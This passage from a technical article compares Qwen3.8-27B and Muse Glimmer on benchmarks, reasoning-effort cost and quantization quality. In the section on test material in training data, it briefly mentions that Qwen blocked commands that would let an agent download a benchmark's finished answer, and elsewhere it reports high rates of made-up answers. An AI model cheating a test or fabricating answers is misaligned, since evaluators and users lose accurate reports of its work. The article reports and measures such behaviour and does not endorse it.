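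Even where a model does beat Opus 4.6, it can still trail the best closed models. The flagship's card lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0. On DeepSWE 1.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.0, which is 31 points above Qwen3.8-27B. Closed models have improved since then. By October 28, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, had ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index and Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of coding agents.

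### Meta's scores for Muse Glimmer

Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quoted on the day, singled out DeepSearchQA, MCP-Atlas, τ-Bench and SWE-Bench. Meta's table compares Muse Glimmer at its default reasoning strength, high, with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. These are the main results for agents:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 75.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 |
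| DeepSearchQA | 74.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 |
| τ³-Banking | 23.5 | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| GAIA2 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| WildClawBench | 47.6 | 43.2 | 37.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 50.2 | 36.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 77.2 | 66.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 43.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 65.9 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| GDPval-AA (a rating, not a percentage) | 953 | 1141 | 811 |

MCP-Atlas tests tool use. The model answers questions by calling more than 20 tool servers, such as those for GitHub and Notion, and another AI model judges whether the answer contains the required facts. DeepSearchQA has 900 hard research questions. The model searches the web, opens pages and compiles a set of answers, and both missing and wrong answers lower its score.

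In τ-Bench, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a simulated customer. Meta reports 78.0 percent on the airline version, 87.1 on retail and 94.1 on telecom, but gives no scores for rivals. The comparison in the table uses τ³-Banking, a harder version in which the model must first find the bank's rules in a collection of documents. GAIA2 and WildClawBench test the model as a personal assistant that works with apps such as email and a calendar. In GDPval-AA, the model produces the kinds of files that professionals in 44 occupations make at work.

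Muse Glimmer clearly beats Gemma on all ten of these tests. It leads Qwen3.6-27B on tool use, web research and assistant work but trails it on command-line, desktop and professional work. Muse Glimmer comes first on 14 of the 24 tests of ability in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Qwen3.6-27B on eight and Gemma on two.

For eight of the 24 tests, including τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, Meta used results from Artificial Analysis for all three models instead of running the tests itself. For τ³-Banking, Artificial Analysis lists 24 percent for Muse Glimmer and 17 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, which match Meta's figures after rounding. For a few other tests, Meta used a rival's own published score, such as the 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified that Alibaba Cloud reported when it announced Qwen3.6-27B.

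### Whether the two companies contradict each other

Meta's technical report appeared in October, two months after Qwen3.8-27B. In it, Meta describes Muse Glimmer as state of the art for its size on agentic benchmarks and says it sets "a new standard" in tool use, multi-step planning and completing tasks. The report still compares the model only with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, using the scores from August. It mentions changes that Artificial Analysis made to two tests in September, so Meta revised the document after the summer but did not add the newer Qwen model.

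The two companies' claims are compatible if read narrowly, since Muse Glimmer can beat Qwen3.6-27B at tool use while Qwen3.8-27B beats Muse Glimmer at coding. The broader claim that Muse Glimmer has "state-of-the-art performance for its size class" was out of date by October unless Alibaba's scores are badly wrong. It is still unclear whether Qwen3.8-27B or Muse Glimmer is better at tool use, because Alibaba's card has no results for MCP-Atlas, DeepSearchQA or τ³-Banking. To match Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B would need to score 13 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B on MCP-Atlas, but only 3.5 points higher on DeepSearchQA.

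### Where Alibaba's figures for Muse Glimmer came from

All eight Muse Glimmer scores on Qwen's card are identical to those Hugging Face published in its launch post on August 10. Copying a rival's published scores is common and has an advantage, since the rival has an incentive to get the best results from its own model. But the two models' scores then come from tests run under different conditions.

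According to Qwen's notes on SWE-bench Pro, all models except Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with a context of 256,000 tokens, and Qwen re-evaluated the other models on the corrected tasks. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* applies this description to the entire table, although the Terminal-Bench row lists a different harness, Terminus.

The note is hard to accept because Meta had obtained the same 51.2 on the original tasks, with a simpler harness that offered only a command line and a file editor. A context of 256,000 tokens would also be about twice the length Meta trained Muse Glimmer to handle. The score for Qwen3.6-27B raises a similar doubt, because the 53.5 in the August table had already appeared in a C# Corner article on that model's release. Qwen's earlier card attributes its SWE-bench results to an internal harness and a context of 200,000 tokens.

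Qwen is much more likely to have reused the two old scores than to have matched both to the decimal in new runs under new conditions. If so, the 10.5-point lead on SWE-bench Pro was measured with Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code on corrected tasks and Muse Glimmer in a basic harness on uncorrected ones.

### How test conditions change a margin: GPQA Diamond

Alibaba and Meta both list scores for Qwen3.6-27B, which can be used to estimate the effect of such differences. On GPQA Diamond, Alibaba's table gives Qwen3.8-27B 89.2 and Muse Glimmer 83.5, a lead of 5.7 points. Qwen reported the first score, and the second came from Artificial Analysis through Meta.

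Qwen reports a score of 87.8 for Qwen3.6-27B, but Artificial Analysis measured 84.2 in its own test, 3.6 points lower. If Qwen3.8-27B's score dropped by the same amount in that test, it would be 85.6, and its lead would shrink to 2.1 points.

Reasoning effort could remove the rest. Qwen3.8-27B thinks at its highest setting, xhigh, by default, and Qwen's card mentions no other setting for its scores. Meta's 83.5 is for high, the second-highest strength. At xhigh, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Muse Glimmer scores 85.6 on GPQA Diamond:

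89.2 − 3.6 − 85.6 = 0

The published lead of 5.7 points, about 11 questions out of 198, disappears without any change to either model. This is an estimate, since the outside test might lower Qwen3.8-27B's score by more or less than its predecessor's. The first correction, for test conditions alone, gives the following results on other benchmarks:

| Test | Published lead of Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B in Alibaba's table | Qwen3.6-27B in Meta's table | Estimated lead under Meta's conditions |
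|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.3 | 63.4 | 60.7 | 18.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 10.5 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 7.2 |
| IFBench | 2.5 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.7 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 77.8 | 3.7 |

OmniDocBench changes the most because, according to its notes, Meta used its own version of the scoring, which grades formulas as ordinary text and matches the model's output to the correct answer in a simpler way. Most of the 15-point lead in Alibaba's table therefore comes from the different scoring rules. The coding leads shrink much less. Raising Muse Glimmer to xhigh adds 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 on SWE-bench Pro, which would still leave Qwen3.8-27B ahead by about 16 and 7 points.

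The method gives an implausible result on OSWorld-Verified. Meta measured 75.6 for Qwen3.6-27B, almost 12 points more than the 63.9 Alibaba reports for its own model. Adding that difference to Qwen3.8-27B's 84.3 would give 96. Meta's setup probably suited the older model better. Meta let the model perform several actions per step, allowed up to 200 steps, and averaged four attempts at each task. Its higher score for Qwen3.6-27B also counts against any suspicion that Meta held back its rival's model.

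In Alibaba's table, Muse Glimmer is 2 points ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at using a computer, but in Meta's it is almost 10 points behind. If Qwen3.6-27B can really reach the 75.6 in Meta's table, Qwen3.8-27B's improvement over it is closer to 9 points than to the 20 Alibaba advertises.

### Sampling, precision and context limits

Sampling settings determine how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. They probably matter little in this comparison, because both companies recommend the same values for the two main settings (a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95), and Qwen reports using them in its main coding tests. A single run can still score high by chance, so Meta repeated most of its own tests three or four times and averaged the results. Qwen mentions averaging over three runs for only a few of its tests.

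Neither company states the numerical precision of the weights it tested for its main table. Developers normally test at 16 bits, but most home users run a 4-bit build. Meta reports an average loss of 1 percent or less from its own 4-bit builds, and Qwen's model card has no such figure.

Context limits can lower a score without anyone noticing. Meta warns that test software counts Muse Glimmer's answer as wrong if the model runs out of context. A llama.cpp server divides the context among simultaneous requests, so a tester who sets 131,072 tokens and runs four questions at once gives each only 32,768. Qwen recommends leaving room for as many as 262,144 tokens of reasoning alone on agentic tasks, so anyone who tests a rival's model with a tighter limit will underrate it.

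### Test material in the training data

A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers in training can score well by remembering them. The risk is high for coding tests, since they use public projects whose maintainers' fixes are often online. Meta says it removed benchmark material from its pre-training data and screened every benchmark for contamination, but it doesn't report how much contamination it found. Qwen's model card mentions no such screening, but it describes a precaution against cheating on NL2Repo-Bench, which requires the model to write an entire code repository. Qwen blocked commands that would have let the model download the finished repository.

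Muse Glimmer scored 94.7 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The contest took place in February 2026, after the January 4 cutoff of the model's pre-training data, so that data can't have included the answers. Meta gives no cutoff for the examples it used in later stages of training. Qwen's model card has no AIME score.

Training can also resemble a test without containing any of its questions. Meta's GAIA2 benchmark follows the same design principles as the simulated lives in which Meta trained Muse Glimmer, and several of GAIA2's creators contributed to the model. Muse Glimmer leads Qwen3.6-27B by 3.3 points on GAIA2, and familiarity with the format may account for some of that lead. It leads by 13 points on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark from researchers outside Meta that uses real tool servers, so that result is better evidence that the model is good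 with tools.

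## Independent tests of answer quality and the cost of long reasoning

Neither company ran both models through the same tests, but outside testers can. The broadest outside measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and agentic work into one number. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Glimmer a score of 35 at its default reasoning effort ("high"), above Gemma 4 31B (30) and slightly below Qwen3.6-27B (38). Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 at its default effort ("xhigh"), according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this was only one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

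Artificial Analysis has also tested both models on these benchmarks:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | Muse Glimmer (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8 | 51.7 |
| τ³-Banking | 48.0 | 23.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 76 | 74 |

Qwen3.8-27B scored higher in independent testing than in Alibaba's own table on all three tests that appear in both. Its 90.5 on GPQA Diamond is the most informative result, because Qwen3.6-27B scored 3.6 points lower on that test in independent testing than in Alibaba's. The new model shows no such drop, so most of its lead on GPQA Diamond seems to be real. Muse Glimmer scored 85.6 at xhigh, about 5 points lower than Qwen3.8-27B.

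Alibaba's model card has no result for τ³-Banking, a test of tool use on which Muse Glimmer had led models of its size. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8-27B scores twice as high as Muse Glimmer on it. Artificial Analysis measured the two models at different times and revised some of its tests in September, so small differences in the table may not mean much, but revisions are unlikely to explain a doubling. Artificial Analysis does not run MCP-Atlas, the tool-use test on which Muse Glimmer had its largest lead over Qwen3.6-27B.

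The models also differ in how they handle questions they can't answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. This hallucination rate was 82 percent for Muse Glimmer in August, against 49 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured about 29 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, although the model answered only 17 percent of the questions correctly. Without web search, users can expect many gaps in either model's knowledge, and Muse Glimmer is much more likely to make up an answer.

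### A harder index on private data

Artificial Analysis replaced the index in late October with a harder version, the first in which most of the test material is private. Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20 and Muse Glimmer 6. These scores can't be compared with the 52 and 35 from August, but Qwen3.8-27B still leads. This is evidence against the idea that it leads only because it saw public test questions in training.

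Muse Glimmer's position among small open models fell sharply. It ranked fifth of 140 in August, according to *Muse Glimmer Benchmarks* (2026), a page from Qubrid AI, a cloud company that sells access to the model. By November it was below the median of 12. There are three possible causes. The new index gives a large role to professional knowledge work, which Artificial Analysis had already identified as Muse Glimmer's weakness. Newer competitors may also have raised the median, and Muse Glimmer's training may have suited the older public tests. The published scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

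Even Qwen3.8-27B fails most of the new tasks. It completes 5.6 percent of Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 0.5 percent of a set of scientific research tasks. Artificial Analysis now tests it less often and suggests a newer Alibaba model, Qwen4 35B A3B. The name indicates a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

### Tests with images

The computer-vision company Roboflow tested both models at low reasoning effort. Roboflow's *Muse Glimmer 30B vs Qwen3.8 27B* (2026) gives these scores:

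| Task | Qwen3.8-27B, mean of three runs | Range of the three runs | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing boxes around objects | 65.7% | 64.6–66.5 | 41.0% |
| Reasoning about an image | 62.0% | 60.3–64.2 | 57.6% |
| Identifying what is shown | 85.4% | 81.3–90.6 | 81.3% |
| Counting | 64.9% | 60.8–68.9 | 66.2% |

Qwen3.8-27B is far better at locating objects, which accounts for about three quarters of its overall lead. It also scores higher on reasoning. On identification and counting, Muse Glimmer's scores fall within the range of Qwen3.8-27B's three runs, so those results don't show that either model is better.

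High reasoning effort hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B find objects, raising its score from 65.7 to 66.1 percent. On the reasoning task, Qwen3.8-27B gained 4 points and Muse Glimmer gained 5.3. This brought Muse Glimmer to 62.9 percent, slightly above Qwen3.8-27B's score at low effort. Muse Glimmer took an average of 10.6 seconds per image and Qwen3.8-27B took 18.0, though Roboflow warns that such times depend partly on how busy the servers are.

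### What 16 problems can settle

The tutorial site KGPTalkie compared the two models on August 15, the day after Qwen3.8-27B came out. It used 16 problems with checkable answers and ran both models on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from Nvidia with 32 GB of memory. This setup is closer to home use than a company's servers are, but 16 problems can show only very large differences.

Each problem is worth 6.25 percentage points. A model that solves 12 of 16 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent, going by the usual 95 percent confidence interval. Giving both models the same problems helps somewhat, because the tester can ignore the ones that both solve or both fail. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is a coin toss. The chance that all of them go to the same model is:

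2 × (½)ⁿ, where n is the number of problems that only one model solves

If two equally good models get different results on five problems, there is a 6.3 percent chance that the same model solves all five. For six problems, the chance is 3.1 percent. A score of 14 to 9 would therefore miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance even if the winner solved every problem the loser did. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points takes a few hundred problems.

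Answers cut off by a token limit add to the uncertainty. Suppose a model solves ten of 16 problems, gets two wrong and runs out of tokens on four. It scores ten, but without the limit it could have scored from ten to 14. This affects Qwen3.8-27B more than Muse Glimmer because it writes more before it answers. The limit is still fair in a test of what a user gets in a fixed time, so a tester should report wrong and cut-off answers separately.

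A single problem can show how differently the models behave, but not which is better overall. In *Qwen 3.8 27B*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user CMay described a private reasoning problem. Among the local models CMay had tried before, only Gemma 4 had solved it. Qwen3.8-27B solved it too, but needed five times as many tokens and took 12 and a half minutes. Muse Glimmer "failed hard", though CMay found it useful for other tasks.

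### Willison's trial of Qwen3.8-27B

Willison gave the 17 GB build his usual test for new models, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model has to write the drawing as SVG, a format that describes shapes in code, without seeing the result. At the default effort, it took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning, then 3,223 tokens of output. The reasoning made up 87 percent of the tokens and was almost three times LM Studio's default limit of 8,192.

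The drawing was the best pelican Willison had got from any model on a local machine. The bicycle frame had the right shape, the bird had a leg on each side, and its wings reached the handlebars. With reasoning off, the model produced 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds. In this drawing, the frame was misshapen, the feet missed the pedals and the wings didn't reach the handlebars. Willison preferred the first drawing but wrote that it was "absolutely not" worth the wait.

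He then asked for an SVG of a circle. The model's reasoning was that the circle should be "a carefully crafted piece", and it covered colour palettes, tick marks and a pulsing glow. Several minutes later the model produced an animated circle, which Willison found beautiful and "entirely not what I had asked for". The long reasoning made the answer worse as well as slower, because it led to features he hadn't requested.

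Willison also tested the model's vision by asking it for bounding boxes (the coordinates of rectangles around objects) for the pelicans in a photograph. Both boxes fitted closely, which agrees with Roboflow's result for object detection.

To display the boxes, Willison had the model build a small web page from a single prompt. At xhigh, the page worked but was heavily over-engineered, with extras like a demonstration scene for people without a photograph. With reasoning off, the page nearly worked but drew the boxes in the wrong places, which he thought a few more prompts would fix. A quick first attempt and a correction might well take less time than one long attempt, but he didn't time that.

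The model also worked in a coding agent called Pi. It read the files of one of Willison's projects to explain how logins worked, and wrote and tested a program that converted the transcript of that session into a readable document.

These trials are good evidence that the default setting can waste a lot of time, but weak evidence of reasoning's effect on quality, since Willison generated one drawing at each setting and the model picks its tokens partly at random. He advises starting with low reasoning effort or none.

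### What the effort setting does

Alibaba describes xhigh effort in Qwen3.8-27B as suited to "complex tasks demanding thorough analysis", medium as a balance of accuracy and speed, and low as a way to save time and cost. The effort setting goes through the chat template, a script that assembles the text the model receives, and the model adjusts the length of its reasoning. The setting doesn't cap the number of tokens.

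The user's program therefore has to pass the setting on correctly. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models and software to run them, gives the command for llama.cpp's server in its guide *Qwen3.8*. The user adds the option `reasoning_effort` to the template's settings. A developer at Pedal Assist Coding tried to lower the effort in another coding agent, OpenCode, and suspected that the change had no effect. Muse Glimmer takes its setting from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The user adds a line such as "Reasoning strength: low", according to the hosting company Doubleword's page for the model.

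A comparison of settings can be misleading if it overlooks differences in sampling or in how earlier reasoning is handled. Unsloth recommends different sampling for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, including a lower temperature (0.7) and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, so someone who only switches off the reasoning isn't using the recommended setup. The model can also keep its earlier reasoning in the context for later turns. Unsloth says this may improve long conversations, but it uses more tokens.

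Once the model has read the prompt, the waiting time is simple to calculate:

waiting time = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second

Willison usually got between 15 and 30 tokens per second. The table applies the formula to his pelican test at those speeds and at two higher ones. He gave no token count for medium effort, so that row is an estimate that assumes medium uses 47 to 70 percent as many tokens as xhigh, the proportions in Artificial Analysis' older and newer indexes.

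| Effort | Tokens | At 15 per second | At 30 | At 60 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 25,499 | 28 min | 14 min | 7 min | 4 min |
| medium (estimate) | 12,000–18,000 | 13–20 min | 7–10 min | 3–5 min | 2–3 min |
| off | 3,715 | 4 min | 2 min | 1 min | 37 s |

Turning off reasoning cuts the wait for a drawing to about a seventh, while doubling the machine's speed only halves it. A user whose machine generates 15 tokens per second with reasoning off gets a drawing about as soon as a user at 100 tokens per second with reasoning on, which is the default.

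Some requests trigger much less reasoning. The investor Tomasz Tunguz ran Qwen3.8-27B on 25 tasks from his own work, such as researching startups and summarizing articles. It averaged 369 tokens and 7.2 seconds per task. Another AI model graded the unlabeled answers, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 8.0 out of 9, the same as a much faster cloud model. Tunguz doesn't name the effort level. In a separate comparison of nine tasks, he found that the model was roughly 30 times slower with reasoning on, according to Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026). He warned that nine tasks were too few for a verdict.

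### Does the lead depend on long reasoning?

Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B at several levels of effort, and its results are the best available evidence. In the table, the August figures for lower effort and for token use come from Qubrid AI's two pages, which relay its results. The minutes per task come from Artificial Analysis' November figures.

| Model and effort | August index | Tokens used | Newer index | Tokens used | Minutes per task |
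|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, xhigh | 52 | 160 million | 20 | 128 million | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium | 44 | 75 million | 18 | 89.3 million | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low | – | – | 16 | 77.3 million | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 35 | 26 million | 10 | 37.5 million | 13.3 |
| Muse Glimmer, high | 35 | 48 million | 6 | 39.5 million | 4.8 |

Much of Qwen3.8-27B's lead depends on reasoning. When it answers without reasoning and Muse Glimmer still reasons, its lead falls from 17 points to zero on the August index and from 14 points to 4 on the newer one. But it also uses fewer tokens than Muse Glimmer in this comparison, little more than half as many on the August index and slightly fewer on the newer one. Roboflow's results, with both models at low effort, also favour Qwen3.8-27B, so it seems to be the stronger model even without long reasoning.

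On the newer index, going from medium to the highest setting, xhigh, adds only 2 points and uses 43 percent more tokens. In August, the same step added 8 points but more than doubled the tokens.

Muse Glimmer is nevertheless much quicker at its default setting. It used about 30 percent as many tokens as Qwen3.8-27B at xhigh on both indexes. The difference in minutes per task is larger, partly because the servers ran Muse Glimmer at 90 tokens per second and Qwen3.8-27B at 56 to 68. Multiplying each model's time by its speed gives an average of about 26,000 tokens per task for Muse Glimmer, 45,000 for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off and 111,000 at xhigh. A home machine that ran both models at 30 tokens per second would take 14, 25 and 61 minutes, respectively, to write those tokens.

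These averages favour Muse Glimmer more than the totals do, even against Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off. They are weighted, so tests with thousands of short questions presumably count for less and long agentic tasks for more. Muse Glimmer appears to use fewer tokens on agentic tasks, but that doesn't always mean it is more efficient. An agent also writes less when it gives up early or overlooks part of the job, and Muse Glimmer seems to do this often, given its low score. Artificial Analysis' summary figures don't include the number of tokens per correctly completed task, which would be a better measure.

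Artificial Analysis lists Muse Glimmer only at high effort, so its index scores don't show how much the model would gain at xhigh or lose at low. A fair test for home users would run the 4-bit builds of both models at every effort level on the same few hundred problems, with a limit on time instead of tokens.

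## What is lost when the models are compressed

Several testers have compared compressed copies of Qwen3.8-27B with the 16-bit original. Compressing the model to four bits does little damage, but compressing it to two bits usually does serious damage on long tasks, and one bit ruins it. There is much less evidence for Muse Glimmer.

### Rounding a block of weights

At 4 bits, quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. In one of llama.cpp's simplest formats, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, and Unsloth gives the formula that turns the codes back into weights:

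restored weight = code × scale

The codes are whole numbers from −8 to 7. The table shows six weights from an invented block. The one furthest from zero is −0.80, so the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8, or 0.10. Dividing a weight by the scale and rounding gives its code.

| Original weight | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
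| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.07 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

A single extreme weight makes the whole block less accurate. If the first weight were −2.40, the scale would be 0.30 and the last three weights in the table would become zero. This is why the formats use small blocks, each with its own scale.

A layer multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the products, so an error of 0.04 in a weight shifts the sum by 0.04 times the incoming number. Many of these shifts cancel out because some are positive and others negative. The remaining error passes to the next layer and eventually changes the probabilities of the next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the compressed copy may pick the other one.

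### Why some layers get more bits

Rounding errors do the most harm in weights that are multiplied by large numbers. To find these weights, makers of compressed models run sample text through the full model and record how large the incoming numbers are. They can then choose a rounding that keeps the errors in these weights small. They also give more bits to entire layers that prove sensitive to rounding.

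Atomic Chat's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, the page for one set of compressed copies, says the layers at the two ends of the network matter more than those in the middle. It also singles out two small groups of weights in Qwen's hybrid design. *Muse Glimmer 30B MLX q4* describes a copy for Macs that stores most weights at 4 bits. The output layer and the attention outputs of the last seven layers get 5 bits, and the small normalization weights stay at full precision. The copy averages 5.06 bits per weight.

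Choosing which layers get extra bits is partly trial and error, because their effects interact. *Qwen3.8 27B Calibrated* reports that extra bits for the output layer and the table that turns tokens into vectors helped with general text, code and mathematics but made tool calling worse. Extra bits for the attention gates did almost nothing alone, but combined with the first change they cancelled the harm to tool calling. Tool calling was the first ability to break in every test.

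### Q4_K_M and NVFP4

Q4_K_M is a mixed scheme of this kind. Its 4-bit layers group weights into blocks of 32 and round them to evenly spaced levels. Each block has an offset as well as a scale, so its levels can cover the actual range of its weights instead of being centred on zero.

NVFP4, an Nvidia format, uses blocks of 16 weights and unevenly spaced levels. Before scaling, the levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. They are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. In the block above, NVFP4 would restore −0.07 almost exactly but turn 0.34 into 0.40.

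NVFP4 takes up about as much space per weight as Q4_K_M's 4-bit layers, so its advantage is mainly speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the RTX 50 series, can calculate directly with NVFP4 numbers. To use this ability fully, the software must also round the numbers that pass between layers, which adds more error. Unsloth's NVFP4 builds round these numbers. Unsloth found that its NVFP4 copy of Qwen3.8-27B and the 16-bit model rank the same token first 97 percent of the time on code and 92 percent on chat.

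### ByteShape's comparison

ByteShape, a company that makes compressed models, released its first builds of Qwen3.8-27B four days after the model came out, using a quick version of its method. In September it released five builds that it had optimized more carefully. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) compares these with other makers' builds on six graphics cards, from the RTX 5060 Ti to the RTX Pro 6000. A build's speed depends on the card, but its quality score is the same on all six. The score is the build's combined benchmark result divided by that of the 16-bit model.

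| Build | Maker | Bits per weight | Share of the 16-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-5 | ByteShape | 3.84 | 99.63% |
| GSQ-RCO-IQ3_S | ISTA-DASLab | 3.50 | 99.43% |
| UD-IQ4_XS | Unsloth | 4.13 | 99.20% |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | Unsloth | 6.10 | 99.05% |
| GPU-4 | ByteShape | 3.23 | 98.72% |
| UD-Q4_K_M | Unsloth | 4.79 | 97.03% |
| GPU-1 | ByteShape | 2.56 | 93.04% |
| UD-IQ2_S | Unsloth | 2.49 | 86.33% |
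| IQ2_XXS | Bartowski | 2.72 | 79.86% |

ByteShape recommends GPU-5, a 13.1 GB file, wherever it fits, and the 11.0 GB GPU-4 where it doesn't. On each of the six cards, no other build it plotted beat any of its own five on both speed and accuracy. ByteShape was testing its own products, and it chose the benchmarks and the competitors. It does acknowledge that the build from ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, came within 0.2 points of GPU-5 with fewer bits.

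The differences among the top scores are probably too small to matter. Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_M scored 2.2 points lower than the company's UD-IQ4_XS, but it has more bits per weight, so it is unlikely to be a worse copy by that much. If chance can move a score by a point or two, the results don't establish that GPU-5 is better than GPU-4, or that either differs from the full model. The drop at two bits is far too large to be explained by chance. Two-bit builds of about the same size also differ by more than 10 points, so the maker's method matters much more than it does at four bits.

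### Closeness to the original is not the same as quality

Many makers rank their builds by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much a compressed copy's token probabilities differ from the original's. Meta minimized the same measure when it distilled Muse Glimmer. Calculating it takes much less computation than running a benchmark, but ByteShape found that it ranked builds poorly. For three of the company's six early builds, no Unsloth build in that comparison was both faster and more accurate on benchmarks, a result that their divergence had not suggested.

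One reason is that the measure counts harmless and harmful changes alike. A compressed copy may word a correct answer differently, or it may get a calculation wrong by changing one token. The blogger edmcman tested compressed versions of a much smaller Qwen model as coding agents and also found that divergence didn't predict performance, though that trial used only one task.

Unsloth defends the measure because a compressed model's answers can change without changing its benchmark score. If a copy gets ten questions wrong that the original got right, and ten right that the original got wrong, twenty answers have changed but the score is the same. Those changes matter to someone who wants a faithful copy, but someone choosing a file for coding or research will learn more from tests of that kind of work.

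### From four bits to one

The most useful outside test of ordinary builds is Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*. Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs to run Unsloth's copies in llama.cpp on three benchmarks that Alibaba had also used. The 16-bit model reproduced Alibaba's published scores on all three.

The 17 GB 4-bit build (Q4_K_M) matched the full 16-bit model on GPQA Diamond, IFBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 10.7 GB 2-bit build did as well on IFBench, slightly worse on GPQA Diamond and noticeably worse on Terminal-Bench. On tasks that both solved, it also wrote about 25 percent more tokens than the 16-bit model. The 2-bit file is 37 percent smaller than the 4-bit one, but the extra tokens would reduce the time saved to about 21 percent if memory bandwidth were the only limit.

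The model stopped working when it was compressed to one bit. Migdał tested two 1-bit builds on GPQA Diamond, and both scored near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The smaller build, a 6.2 GB file, scored below that. More reasoning made the results worse. At the highest effort, the 1-bit builds more often reasoned until they ran out of tokens and returned an empty answer.

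Unsloth, which made these files, also advises against using 1-bit copies for tool calling, because they may fail to call a tool or keep calling tools without stopping. It considers them usable for very short general-knowledge questions but recommends a 2-bit build even for those. The 6.2 GB copy ranks the same token first as the original about 72 percent of the time, but in an answer with thousands of tokens of reasoning, it can go wrong at any of them.

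The next table shows these results alongside the total memory (graphics plus main memory) that Unsloth recommends for Qwen3.8-27B. The quality figures for 6, 3 and 2 bits are from ByteShape, and the others are from Migdał.

| Bits | Memory needed | Quality in short tests and Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 GB | the standard for comparison |
| 8 | 31 GB | no clear loss on GPQA Diamond or IFBench |
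| 6 | 24 GB | 99% of the full score for a build with 6.1 bits per weight |
| 4 | 16–19 GB | no clear loss on three benchmarks |
| 3 | 13–16 GB | 94–99% of the full score, depending on the build |
| 2 | 9–11 GB | 80–96% of the full score, depending on the build |
| 1 | 7–8 GB | about chance on GPQA Diamond |

Unsloth has since replaced the 2-, 4- and 8-bit files that Migdał tested, so anyone who downloads a build of the same name now gets a different file. Migdał left the KV cache at 16 bits, so these tests don't measure any quality that may be lost by compressing the cache to fit a longer context.

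### Small errors over a long task

In an agentic task, the model keeps rereading its own earlier output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. On DeepSWE, the coding benchmark on which Qwen3.8-27B improved so much over its predecessor, a task takes about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. If one call in 1,000 contained a fatal mistake, an agent would get through 150 calls 86 percent of the time. At one in 200, it would do so only 47 percent of the time. Real agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the true effect is milder.

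Unsloth compared compressed copies with the original 16-bit model by having each continue 300 prompts for 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. Its 2-bit build UD-Q2_K_XL matched the original about 25 percent of the time, and the next smaller build less than 10 percent. A different continuation can be just as good, so this test doesn't measure how many tasks the compressed copies would fail.

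*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) collects DeepSWE results that Unsloth had published for many copies of Qwen3.8-27B, and adds new tests of three copies made with the NariQ method. Kim works at Nari Labs, which distributes those three copies. Each percentage in the table compares a copy with the 16-bit model in the same tester's setup.

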